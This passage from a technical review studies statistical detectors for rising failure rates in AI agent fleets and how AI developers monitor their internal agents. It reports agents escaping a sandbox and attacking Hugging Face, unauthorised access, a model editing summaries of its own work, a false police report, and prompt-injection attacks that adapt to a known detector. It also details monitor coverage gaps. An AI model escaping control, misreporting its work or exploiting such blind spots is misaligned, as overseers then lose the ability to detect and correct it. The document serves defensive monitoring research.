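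They also prove that, under certain conditions, two copies of the system with different priors end up with the same beliefs when fed the same data. But the assumed rates of change can produce this agreement even when the data carry no information. In the hidden Markov filter, alerts carry no information if $u$ equals $v$. If $\alpha$ is 1% and $\beta$ is 4%, the probability of degradation then still settles at 20% from any starting point, a figure determined entirely by the assumed values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

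Another of their theorems gives two conditions for using the observations to tell the hidden parts apart. Each part must affect the observations in its own way, and there must be at least as many observed quantities as hidden ones. Daily totals fail the second condition, since they supply one quantity for the three unknowns $p$, $s$ and $f$. Banerjee and Raju warn that the conditions can also fail in CENTRY, when data, hardware and model problems look alike from outside. They suggest training the system on a database of past behaviour whose causes are known from controlled experiments, audits and incident investigations. An operator without such records would have to rely on the prior to choose between causes that produce the same behaviour.

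## How have change detectors performed on AI agents and models?

Most of the delays given so far come from formulas or from simulations of an invented fleet. The six studies in this section ran detectors on AI agents, language models or simulations of them, but none used alert totals from a real fleet. They monitored violations in short benchmark runs, the behaviour of simulated groups, or a single agent's run or answer. Their results therefore can't confirm that a detector would catch a 50% rise in a fleet's failure rate in about three days. They do show how these methods perform outside idealized conditions, and several of the problems they found would affect a fleet too.

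### Violations in benchmark runs

The detectors in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* come closest to the fleet problem because they use a sequence of violations to test whether the violation rate has risen. Agents built on GPT-4.1 mini carried out banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in tool results. An agent committed a violation if it sent money to the attacker's account or changed the password to one the attacker wanted. A program checked the final state of the simulated bank after every task, so the detectors in effect had a perfect monitor for these two violations.

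The study compared two detectors that treated a violation rate of up to 5% of tasks as normal. One used the likelihood ratio for a rise to 50%. The other, a mixture, averaged the likelihood ratios for many possible rates. Each raised an alarm when its score reached 20, a threshold that limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% per run. An alarm ended the run permanently.

The first test replayed 48 recorded runs of four tasks each, with an attack on every task. The single-rate detector raised an alarm in 31 runs and the mixture detector in 25. Either detector would have prevented only 0.44 violations per run, out of an average of 2.00, because few violations remained by the time an alarm was possible. One violation multiplies the single-rate detector's score by 10, and an alarm requires a score of 20, so that detector needs at least two violations to raise an alarm. In another 150 recorded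 runs of eight tasks each, with attacks on only some of the tasks, the single-rate detector raised an alarm in 48 runs and the mixture detector in 45.

Neither detector raised an alarm in 48 unattacked runs. This is weak evidence that false alarms are rare, because those runs had no recorded violations, and a detector that counts violations can't raise an alarm without any. Even if the runs had been a fair test, 48 runs without an alarm would be compatible with a false-alarm chance of up to about 6% per run.

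The second test was live, with 24 tasks per run and 48 runs per condition. A second language model acted as the attacker and had access to the detector's rule and the current score.

| Detector | Runs stopped by an alarm | Tasks carried out per run | Violations per run | Violations per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 48 | 24.0 | 12.00 | 0.50 |
| Single rate | 38 of 48 | 16.7 | 4.71 | 0.28 |
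| Mixture | 45 of 48 | 12.2 | 3.81 | 0.31 |

The mixture allowed 0.90 fewer violations per run than the single-rate detector (95% interval 0.42 to 1.35). But it also stopped runs earlier, and it allowed slightly more violations per task carried out. According to the paper, the 68% fall in violations under the mixture happened partly because the agents did less work. An operator would have to decide whether the fall in violations was worth losing half the tasks.

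The paper concludes that an assurance based on a finite test depends on what observation and control continue after the test. It adds that statistical monitoring isn't enough over short runs, and that agents also need access limits and checks while they work.

The violation rate in these tests rose from 5% to 50%, which is a very large shift for a fleet. A rise of that size yields about 0.83 units of log-likelihood evidence per task, while the example fleet needs 200,000 tasks to collect 2.16, so each benchmark task provided as much evidence as roughly 77,000 fleet tasks. The tests show that sequential detectors can limit damage when violations become very common. They provide little evidence about detecting a small rise in a rare failure, where bad days and monitor errors matter much more.

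### Groups of agents

Helm and colleagues monitored the answers of a group of agents instead of counting violations. Five agents built on GPT-4o mini each stored answers to some of 50 questions and asked one another about the rest. The correct answers to ten of the questions kept changing. The researchers compared the agents' answers over time and summarized the group's state as one number per step, which they tracked with a Shewhart chart.

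To test detection, the researchers made one agent replace up to 75% of its answers with a planted phrase from step 400 onwards. When the share of planted replies rose to 75% within 10 steps, a chart with adaptive limits raised several alarms in a row. When the rise took 800 steps, the charted number mostly stayed within the limits, because the limits moved with it. With the slow change, the other agents' accuracy fell gradually and settled at a lower level than after the sudden change.

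The team then ran 100 simulations for each of three cases: no rogue agent, a fast change and a slow one. Calling a language model in every simulation would have cost too much, so they replaced it with a simple program that looked up stored answers. With limits five standard deviations wide, the slow change was almost indistinguishable from no change. The team reported the share of runs outside the limits at each step, but no detection delay or mean time to false alarm that could be compared with the theory.

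Larger simulations had up to 100,000 agents, and the chart monitored a panel of 100. In one of them, 100 rogue agents spread the planted phrase to 57% of the others, yet the chart was outside its limits only 0.65 times as often as in matching runs without rogue agents. The panel always included a rogue agent, which should have made detection easier, since a random panel of that size would include one only about 10% of the time. In a setting with fewer questions, a single rogue agent spread the phrase to every other agent. In groups of 1,000 or more, this raised the alarm rate to only 1.4 to 1.8 times normal, an increase that an operator could easily attribute to chance.

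These charts also had an advantage over live charts, because the method calculated each step's number from all the steps, including later ones. For live use, Helm and colleagues suggest fixing the scale from a reference period, but warn that an adversary active during that period could distort it.

*Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) used a finance simulation to test whether a change in agents' behaviour can give earlier warning than a count of violations. The agents' decisions fell into eight categories, one of them prohibited. One detector tracked how often the prohibited category occurred. The other compared the mix of all eight categories with the expected mix, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Both received 400 decisions per step and had thresholds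 that gave a false-positive rate of at most 5% on clean runs. The median warning before prohibited decisions passed 10% of the total was 65 steps for the behaviour statistic and 12 steps for the violation count.

The scenario made this result almost inevitable. In every drifting run, the mix of permitted decisions began to change 70 steps before the share of prohibited ones began to rise, so the violation count could not have warned of the drift during those steps. The researchers acknowledge this and don't claim that the behaviour statistic is better in general. The behaviour statistic also wasn't especially fast. If the count's warning came after the prohibited share started to rise, the drift had begun at least 82 steps before the 10% mark, so the behaviour statistic took at least about 17 steps, or 7,000 decisions, to respond.

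The simulation also leaves out harmless shifts in behaviour, the case that would worry a bank most. A new product or a busy season could change the mix of permitted decisions without leading to any violations, and the behaviour statistic would then raise a false alarm. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues note that the statistic can also miss harm that leaves the monitored proportions unchanged.

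### Single runs and single answers

The largest of the six studies, *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, tested detection within individual runs. It used 2,823 runs by agents built on three open models and one commercial one. (In the introduction, 770 of these are live runs with real tools, but in a later section all of them are.) The method trained a small network on healthy runs to predict each step's text, uncertainty and tool use from the previous steps. It then accumulated the prediction errors with CUSUM, using a threshold that 5% of healthy runs would typically exceed.

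In most of the failed runs, the researcher had injected the fault, so its start time was known. The detector was much better at catching abnormal behavior by the agent than incorrect content. Across nine sets of runs, it caught between 48% and 100% of agents stuck in a loop, but at most 50% of garbled tool results and at most 20% of cases where a tool returned the wrong document.

CUSUM needed time to accumulate evidence. It caught 40 percentage points more failures than a detector with no memory when the run continued for nine or more steps after the fault, but only 9 points more when three or fewer steps remained. On AFTraj-2K, a set of runs that another team had collected, 61% of failures ended within three steps of their onset. CUSUM scored a failed run higher than a healthy one about 75% of the time on this set, but at its threshold, it caught only 4.8% of failures.

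Thresholds set on one model also failed on another. The study calibrated a detector on Qwen 2.5 and used it on Llama 3.1 with the same tasks, tools and faults. The detector ranked failed runs above healthy ones only 53% of the time, when chance would give 50%, and flagged 75% of healthy runs. After recalibration on healthy Llama runs, it ranked failed runs above healthy ones 89% of the time. The poor results therefore came from the old calibration, not from Llama runs being especially hard to judge.

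Failures that nobody had injected were harder to detect. Of 30 runs without injected failures, 11 failed. Seven of these stopped without an answer, and a five-line check for an empty or unfinished final step caught all seven. The statistical detectors caught one of the three runs with invented figures. Even after recalibration on runs with the same sampling settings, they flagged 36% of healthy runs. In another comparison, checks that recomputed a run's total from its tool results caught 60% of failures and flagged none of the 63 healthy runs. The statistical detector caught 54% of failures and flagged 11 of the healthy runs.

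*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* measured how quickly detectors detect the start of an invented passage within an answer. It used 2,700 answers from RAGTruth, a dataset in which people had marked the invented passages, and 943 of the answers contained at least one. The detectors used 33 measurements per token. At one false alarm per 100 tokens, the best-known detectors should in theory need only about 1.3 tokens. A CUSUM built on a neural network's scores caught only 24% of cases, and took 11.5 tokens on average to catch them.

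The study also checked the delay law on these data. The network's score carried about 0.78 units of evidence per token, compared with an estimated 3.5 in the measurements. With 0.78, the law predicts $\ln 100 / 0.78$, or 5.9 tokens, about half the observed delay. Most of the remaining error comes from correlation between neighbouring scores. The standard correction for correlation makes the prediction far worse, at 126 tokens, because it assumes delays much longer than the correlation lasts. An operator whose alerts come in runs of bad days should therefore check a predicted delay by simulation before relying on it.

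Most of the improvement came from better scores, with a smaller part from adding them up over time. A simple linear score took 30.8 tokens to detect the change. Replacing it with a nonlinear score cut the delay by 12.9 tokens, and accumulating the nonlinear scores with CUSUM cut it by another 4.5. An operator with a mediocre monitor may likewise gain more from improving it than from replacing the detector.

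*Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* (Shukla, 2025) combines about 15 measures of an agent system, including cost, safety and user feedback. Its method sets a moving-average limit for each group of measures and flags unusual combinations. Compared with fixed limits, the method cut the average detection time from 12.3 to 5.6 seconds and the false-positive rate from 4.5% to 0.9% over ten simulated runs in which agents drifted from their goal.

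Ten simulated runs is a small sample, and the times in seconds depend on how fast the simulated events arrive. Shukla reports that the method is 2.3 to 3.9 seconds faster than fixed limits across all kinds of anomaly, but the goal-drift figures imply 6.7 seconds. Shukla also describes two weeks of logs from a production assistant, with 8,400 events that two people labelled independently. These logs are the most realistic data in any of these studies, but the main improvement reported comes from the simulations.

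### A failing run and a shifted rate

A detector that spots failing runs has to find signs of trouble before each run ends. Even a perfect one would not reveal a shift in the failure rate. In the example fleet, the ten extra failures after a shift might look exactly like the 20 on a normal day.

Conversely, a tool that is a poor safeguard for single runs can still help detect a shift. If its sensitivity stayed constant at 24% and it raised no false alerts, detecting the 50% rise would take about 13 days under the delay law.

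False alerts matter more for the fleet. Flagging 11 of 63 healthy runs may be tolerable if each flag only triggers a second check that takes little effort, but at that rate the example fleet would have about 35,000 false alerts a day, and the shift would add about four alerts. In the telemetry study, a check for whether a tool's result has a valid form flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs, but that result is still compatible with a rate that would give the fleet about 330 false alerts a day.

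A monitor that doesn't transfer between models could also set off a fleet alarm after a model switch, even if the agents fail no more often than before. If a fleet switched from Qwen to Llama and its monitor's false-alert rate went from 5% to 75%, alerts would rise from about 10,000 a day to about 150,000.

### Delays that leave out the misses

Some of these studies average the detection delay only over cases where the detector raised an alarm. This makes the detector look faster than it is, because the cases that take longest to detect are most likely to end before an alarm.

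The bias can be large when runs are short. For example, two detectors might each have a constant chance of raising an alarm after every task following a shift, with average delays of 4 and 20 tasks. If every run ends four tasks after the shift, the first detects 68% of shifts and the second 19%. But their average delays in the detected cases are 2.1 and 2.4 tasks, so they look almost equally fast.

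The replay of AgentDojo runs is a real example of how leaving out misses can make a detector look faster. In the four-task runs, counting only those where the detector raised an alarm, the average delay was 2.36 tasks for the mixture and 2.68 for the single-rate detector. The single-rate detector raised alarms in six more runs. The averages imply that all six came on the fourth and last task, so they lengthened its average delay and prevented no violations. If every miss counts as four tasks, both averages become 3.1. Even four tasks is too short for a miss, since an alarm would have come after the fourth task if it came at all.

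The same problem affects the comparison of hallucination detectors. The CUSUM with the neural network's scores took 11.5 tokens but caught only 24% of invented passages, while a nonlinear score without CUSUM took 17.9 tokens and caught 40%. The study therefore also reports an average delay that counts each miss as the number of tokens left in the answer. On that measure, the delays are between 56 and 66 tokens.

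Counting a missed shift as a delay lasting to the end of the run still makes the result depend on run length. A fuller report would give the percentage of all shifts, including missed ones, that were detected within one day, two days, five days and so on. Readers could then compare detectors at the delay that matters to them.

### Comparing the designs

The studies limit false alarms in such different ways that nobody could rank their detectors from the published figures.

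| What the test monitored | Data | Limit on false alarms | Measure of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations in banking tasks | Benchmark runs, recorded and live | 5% chance per run | Tasks until the alarm, in runs of 4 to 24 tasks |
| Answers of a group of agents | Simulated groups | Two, three or five standard deviations at each step | Share of runs outside the limits at each step |
| Decisions of bank agents | Simulated decisions | 5% false-positive rate on clean runs | Steps of warning before violations pass 10% |
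| Steps of an agent's run | Agent runs, mostly with injected faults | Typically 5% of healthy runs | Share of failures caught |
| Tokens of an answer | Real answers with human labels | One per 100 tokens | Tokens after onset, with and without misses |
| Measures of an agent workflow | Simulated workflows | 0.9% false positives in the main test | Seconds until detection |

A 5% limit per run means something very different for a run of four tasks than for a run of 300 steps, and none of these limits gives the false alarm rate of a detector that runs for years. The hallucination study comes closest, because it joins the clean answers into one long stream and measures the average number of tokens between false alarms. An operator could measure the time between false alarms in the same way, by joining days that auditors have confirmed to be normal.

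The advantage of simulated data is that the researcher knows when the change happened. But the researcher also chooses what the change looks like, and that choice can determine the result, as it did in the finance simulation. Injecting faults into real agents is a reasonable compromise, but the detectors in the telemetry study did much better on injected faults than on the few natural failures.

In the studies of single runs and answers, detectors had little time to collect evidence, for example a run of four tasks or the three steps between a fault and the end of a run. A fleet keeps producing alerts after each run ends, so detection could be easier for a fleet than these results suggest, as long as the shift lasts and the monitor is accurate. But none of the six studies tested detectors against a baseline that varied from week to week, or against thousands of agents failing together because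 of a broken tool.

Some of these results are easier for outsiders to check than others. The telemetry study's code, runs and result tables are public, and Shukla links to code and anonymised logs. The AgentDojo study's main predictions were fixed in advance, and the paper lists the ones that failed, but it was published without the code or run records.

### What a convincing fleet trial would report

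A convincing trial would first report the fleet's ordinary behaviour: the number of tasks and alerts each day, how much the daily totals varied compared with a Poisson distribution, and whether bad days came in runs. The operator would choose the detector, the threshold and the intended mean time to false alarm before the trial and not adjust them afterwards.

To show with 95% confidence that a detector averages at least 1,000 days between false alarms, an operator would need about 3,000 days with no shift and no false alarm. That is more than eight years for one fleet, or 300 days for ten similar, independent fleets monitored at the same time. In a shorter trial, the operator could test a weaker claim, such as a mean of 100 days, and use resampled historical data to check the longer mean.

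The trial would also need shifts with known start dates. Natural shifts could take years to occur, and nobody may know when they began. An operator could stage shifts in a harmless kind of failure, for example by making agents omit a required note more often from a date that only the trial's organisers know. Twenty staged shifts of 50% in a fleet like the example would be enough to estimate the average delay to within about 0.7 days. Some shifts should be smaller, affect only one group of agents or build up slowly, because theory predicts long delays in those cases.

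For each staged shift, the report would list whether the detector raised an alarm, how many days it took, and how many extra failures happened before the alarm, with every miss counted. It would also compare the detector with a simple limit on the daily total, set to give the same false alarm rate, because the added complexity is only justified if the detector performs better.

Auditors would have to check random samples of flagged and unflagged tasks throughout the trial to tell whether the monitor itself has changed, because staged shifts don't show this. The trial should also include at least one change of model, with the old thresholds kept at first, so that readers can see how many new alerts came from failures and how many from a monitor that no longer fits the model.

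## What do AI developers' own monitoring systems record, and what do they miss?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already collect much of the data that a fleet trial would need, because all three monitor the agents working inside their own companies. They have published a good deal about how these monitors work, but very few of the numbers an outsider would need to interpret a change in the total number of alerts.

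### From a transcript to a human responder

OpenAI's post *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes four layers of monitoring. Activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, do the first screening. The model-based reviewer mentioned in the introduction comes next, and an investigative agent follows up on whatever the reviewer flags. For sensitive work, a final layer compares the transcript with outside evidence, such as network logs, before deciding whether to bring in a person.

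The number of alerts depends on whether an operator counts them before or after review. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI sets the probes to catch as many cases as possible and accepts that some alerts will be false. Suppose the probes in the example fleet catch every failure but also flag 1% of clean tasks. By the delay law, a detector that counts these flags needs about 280 days to detect a 50% rise in failures. If the reviewer then dismisses 99% of the false alerts and mistakenly dismisses 20% of the real ones, 36 alerts a day remain before the shift and 44 after it, and the delay falls to about eight days. An operator with a similar system should therefore count alerts after review, even though review loses some failures.

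OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes don't flag. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), an article on the October post, reports that OpenAI does this because it is still assessing whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. The sample can be used to estimate how many failures the probes miss. If they missed 4 of the example fleet's 20 daily failures, the sample would contain about six of the missed failures in a month. Multiplying by 20 gives an estimate of 120 missed failures, with a standard error of about 49. This estimate leaves out any missed failures that the reviewer, which is also a monitor, doesn't recognise.

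Two large streams are sent directly to the reviewer without passing through the probes: the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) of OpenAI's most advanced models, and OpenAI employees' use of Codex, the company's coding agent. An operator would need separate baselines for streams that pass through different monitoring layers.

Anthropic's automated monitors mostly review transcripts of internal use afterwards. DeepMind's prototype works similarly. *Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) reports that the prototype has analysed a million coding tasks and passes its findings to people for review. The example fleet would produce that many tasks in five days. DeepMind used the results to build a live monitor for another agent, Gemini Spark.

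Shah and Flynn report that most of the events the prototype flagged came from agents misunderstanding a request or being too eager to fulfil it, rather than from adversarial intent. An alert is still correct if the agent broke a rule without adversarial intent, for example by deleting a user's data through overeagerness, so a count of failures should include such events. Shah and Flynn don't say how many tasks the prototype flagged.

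### How much of the traffic the monitors see

Coverage is the share of agents' activity that a monitor checks. According to Diario TI's (2026) comparison of the three developers, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report states that most high-risk internal use takes place on monitored systems but gives no percentage. Anthropic reviewed only a 0.2% sample of some traffic, and that traffic included the cybersecurity evaluations in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

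At a sampling rate of 0.2%, the example fleet would average one alert every 25 days. Under the delay law, detecting a 50% rise in the failure rate would take more than four years, as it would with random audits at the same rate. A single failure would have a 1 in 500 chance of being sampled.

Anthropic has since widened its monitoring. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) acknowledges that the company had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It says offline monitoring now covers most other internal use of its most advanced agents. Anthropic also built a classifier that blocks attempts to leave a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

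According to Diario TI, OpenAI monitors every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. By November, OpenAI said it was monitoring its frontier models in most internal and external settings, including all internal deployments that use tools. These statements describe the types of work the system should cover, and the share it actually covers can be lower.

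*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week external review that began on 21 July. The two reviewers came from METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety research organisations. They could read OpenAI's internal code and the monitors' configuration, and they interviewed about a dozen staff. One of their main aims was to estimate how much of the agents' activity was monitored. Diario TI reports that they found about 10% of the Codex traffic OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July. The review covered the system as it stood on 21 July, and OpenAI says it has fixed most of the faults they found.

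The effect of a 10% gap in monitoring depends on which tasks are missing. If the gap is spread evenly over all tasks, it acts like a small loss of sensitivity, and the example fleet's detection delay grows from 3.2 days to about 3.6. But if the missing tenth is all one kind of work, failures in that work could double without adding any alerts.

Closing such a gap also increases the alert total, in the example from 18 to 20 a day, even though the agents fail no more often. A CUSUM designed for a rise of that size would raise an alarm after about five weeks, and investigators would look for a nonexistent fault in the agents.

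METR, an outside reviewer, also tested part of Anthropic's monitoring for three weeks in March and found several new weaknesses (METR, 2026). Anthropic has fixed some of them, and none severely undermined the main claims of its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. According to Diario TI, METR reviewed the August risk report in October and again pointed to areas with reduced coverage. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a broader pilot assessment of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

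A safety system can fail to cover a whole stream of traffic for months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters meant to stop models from helping build biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. These filters block dangerous answers and don't monitor agents, but the same fault could affect an agent monitor. A change detector would not find such a gap, because the filters had been off on those chats from the start and there was no earlier alert count to compare against. An operator would have to notice that one stream had no alerts while similar streams had some.

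### The Hugging Face incident as a test of detection

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety* (Graber, 2026) summarises the published record. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of runs. About 1,200 agents found a message board that some of them had improvised, and 684 attacked Hugging Face. For about thirty hours only a minority attacked, and then most of the others on the board joined within a day.

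Diario TI, citing the October post, reports that OpenAI's misalignment monitors were not active in the evaluation where this began. The monitors raised no alerts there, so no detector that relies on their alerts could have helped.

With working monitors, a detector would not need to be sensitive to catch an attack of this size. In the peak hour, 100 agents joined, so a monitor that flagged only one in ten of them would have raised ten alerts, compared with the example fleet's average of less than one an hour. Even a 0.2% random sample of runs would have had about a 75% chance of including at least one of the 684 attackers. But most of them joined after others had been attacking for more than a day, so the fleet's total would have shown the size of the attack too late to prevent it.

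Chetan Arora of Monash University told The Indian Express that no single agent looked suspicious and that the danger emerged only in the group as a whole. But when OpenAI later replayed the recorded behaviour through its strengthened monitors, they alerted the security team at a point about 30 minutes after the agents first left their test environment, more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face's systems. If the replay is a fair guide, a monitor that looked for escapes could have caught the problem in single runs, before there was much of a group to observe.

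OpenAI ran the replay itself, and Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation. The company had also expanded its monitoring after the incident, when it already knew what the incident looked like. Even without that advantage, one success would be weak evidence of high sensitivity, because a system that caught only half of such incidents would pass a single test half the time.

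A replay also gives almost no information about false alerts, because it covers only a period in which something went wrong. A monitor that flagged every task would also have passed, and would have detected the problem earlier. To find the false-alert rate, OpenAI would have to run the same monitors at the same thresholds on ordinary traffic and have people check what they flag. To show with 95% confidence that false calls to the security team average less than one a month, it would need about three months without any.

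The false-alert rate affects how likely an alert is to be real. Suppose there is one real incident a year, and the system always catches it. If the system also raises one false alert a month, about 8% of its alerts are real. With one false alert a day, only 0.3% are, and a team that gets an alert like the one in the replay may well leave it until the next morning.

A case from September is better evidence about speed, because it happened during a live training run. A model reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused the reinforcement learning of its most advanced models while it strengthened containment. This too is a single correct alert, so we can't tell from it how many false alerts the team receives. Diario TI reports that OpenAI acknowledges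 false alerts as one limit of its notifications to staff, so the number is probably not negligible.

### Human review takes time and people

When OpenAI's system is set to call people, its most urgent security alerts typically reach them within 15 minutes. According to Diario TI, the system calls people only during working hours for alerts outside frontier training, and it doesn't call them at all for internal Codex traffic. If working hours are eight hours a day, Monday to Friday, an alert raised at a random time waits about 15 hours on average. That is a long delay if an agent is breaking into a server, but it adds less than a day to the time needed to detect a shift in the failure rate.

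According to the same comparison, Anthropic's human reviews run days behind. The comparison also mentions a false report that a model sent to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, which Anthropic discovered 72 days later, on 28 September. If a detector counts only failures that people have confirmed, its delay includes the full review time.

The monitors can also raise more alerts than people can handle. Anthropic had this problem with a different kind of flag, raised on faulty training environments. By spring 2026, its automated system was finding problems faster than people could judge and fix them. During a roughly month-long freeze that began in April, the company flagged more than 10% of the environments it was using. Reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, which left faulty environments in training longer.

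An operator who can't review every alert does best to review a random sample each day. With a false-alert rate of 1 in 1,000, reviewing all of the example fleet's 220 to 230 daily alerts cuts the detection delay from 31 days to 3.2, as calculated earlier. The share of reviewed alerts that reviewers confirm rises from 9% to 13% after the shift. If they can review only 50 alerts a day, a detector that combines this share with the total number of alerts takes about 11 days. Reviewing less than a quarter of the alerts therefore achieves most of the reduction in delay.

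Reviewing alerts in order of arrival would be much worse than reviewing a random sample. With 220 alerts and 50 reviews a day, the backlog after a month would be 5,100 alerts, or 102 days of work. A shift that began then would not show up in the reviewers' results for more than three months. An operator should still send urgent alerts to people first, but must keep those reviews out of the random sample because urgent alerts will include a higher share of real failures.

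Confirmed failures can also rise or fall because reviewers' standards change. Anthropic says it is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag on a training environment. If an operator did the same for alerts about agents, and reviewers went from dismissing 20% of real failures to dismissing 5%, confirmed failures would rise by 19% even if the agents failed no more often than before.

Reviewing old records is possible but expensive. OpenAI had kept 50 petabytes of data on its agents' activity without knowing what was in it. After a series of incidents, it began to review the data, which costs it more than \$500,000 a day, according to The Indian Express.

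### What a fleet detector would need

ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes OpenAI's warning that its incident reports are individual cases and don't reflect how often misalignment occurs. In one report, OpenAI counted 27 instances in which a model edited summaries of its own work. Outsiders can't calculate a rate from that count without knowing how many summaries OpenAI checked.

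The table lists the quantities that a fleet detector needs, or that an operator needs to interpret its alarms, and shows what information the developers' posts and the press accounts named above contain about each.

| Quantity | What is public |
|---|---|
| Tasks per day | No daily figures. DeepMind gives a total of one million coding tasks |
| Alerts per day | No figures |
| Coverage | OpenAI lists the types of work it monitors, and reviewers found that about 10% of Codex traffic may have gone unreviewed. Anthropic samples some traffic at 0.2%. DeepMind gives no value |
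| Sensitivity | Single successes, such as OpenAI's replay, but no rate for naturally occurring failures |
| False-alert rate | No figures. OpenAI says its probes accept false alerts |
| Dates of monitor changes | Approximate. OpenAI and Anthropic both expanded their monitoring after July 2026 |

According to Shah and Flynn, DeepMind tracks coverage, recall (the share of misaligned behaviour that the monitors catch) and time to response. The first two are the coverage and sensitivity in the table. Their post gives no values for any of the three, but suggests that DeepMind has at least tried to measure them.

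Sensitivity is the hardest quantity to measure, even for the developer. OpenAI's October post has sections on tests with recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and on audits of current internal traffic. The audits are probably a better guide to sensitivity than the tests, since simulated attacks may be easier to catch than natural failures. A 2026 Anthropic risk document also has a section on evaluating the company's offline monitoring.

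The other quantities should mostly be in the developer's records. A developer presumably knows how many tasks its agents did yesterday and when it last changed a monitor. It may have commercial reasons to keep the task count secret, and might instead publish an index of the alert rate, with the normal rate set to 100. An index of 150 would be of little use, though, because it could mean three alerts instead of two, which is probably chance, or 300 instead of 200, which is unlikely to be chance.

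Developers could easily publish the dates on which they changed their monitors, and these dates are very important for interpreting alert totals from 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic both began monitoring more traffic after July, so their totals probably rose whether or not their agents got worse. A developer that has kept its transcripts can run a new monitor over the old transcripts to get a comparable baseline. Anthropic did part of this in August, when it ran automated monitors over transcripts of recent internal evaluations to look for escapes.

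OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes the system closest to a detector for a fleet of deployed agents. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI tracks misalignment flags across training steps to spot new behaviours and regressions, and uses the results to help decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. OpenAI doesn't say whether a statistical rule or a person looking at a graph decides that the flags have risen, and it gives no false-alarm rate. Shifts are also harder to detect in training than in a stable fleet, because training is meant to change the model's behaviour, which moves the baseline.

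That post does not describe any use of sequential change detection on alert totals, and neither do Anthropic's August post, Shah and Flynn's article, or NDTV Profit's and Diario TI's accounts of OpenAI's layers. A developer could well be using CUSUM or a similar method without having said so.

OpenAI names several obstacles to detecting a shift in failure rate. Changes in users, tasks and settings make models hard to compare, rare failures may take a long time to observe, and monitors may miss some of them. One of its remedies is to have different models continue the same past conversations from the same point, which keeps the workload constant. For tasks with tools, however, another model has to simulate the tools' responses, and an agent that notices the simulation may behave differently.

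In certain external deployments of its most capable models, OpenAI doesn't routinely pass flagged cases to its own human reviewers, but business customers can have alerts sent to their security teams. These customers know how many tasks their agents do each day, so they could run a CUSUM on the alerts themselves, but they would need OpenAI to announce every change to the monitor.
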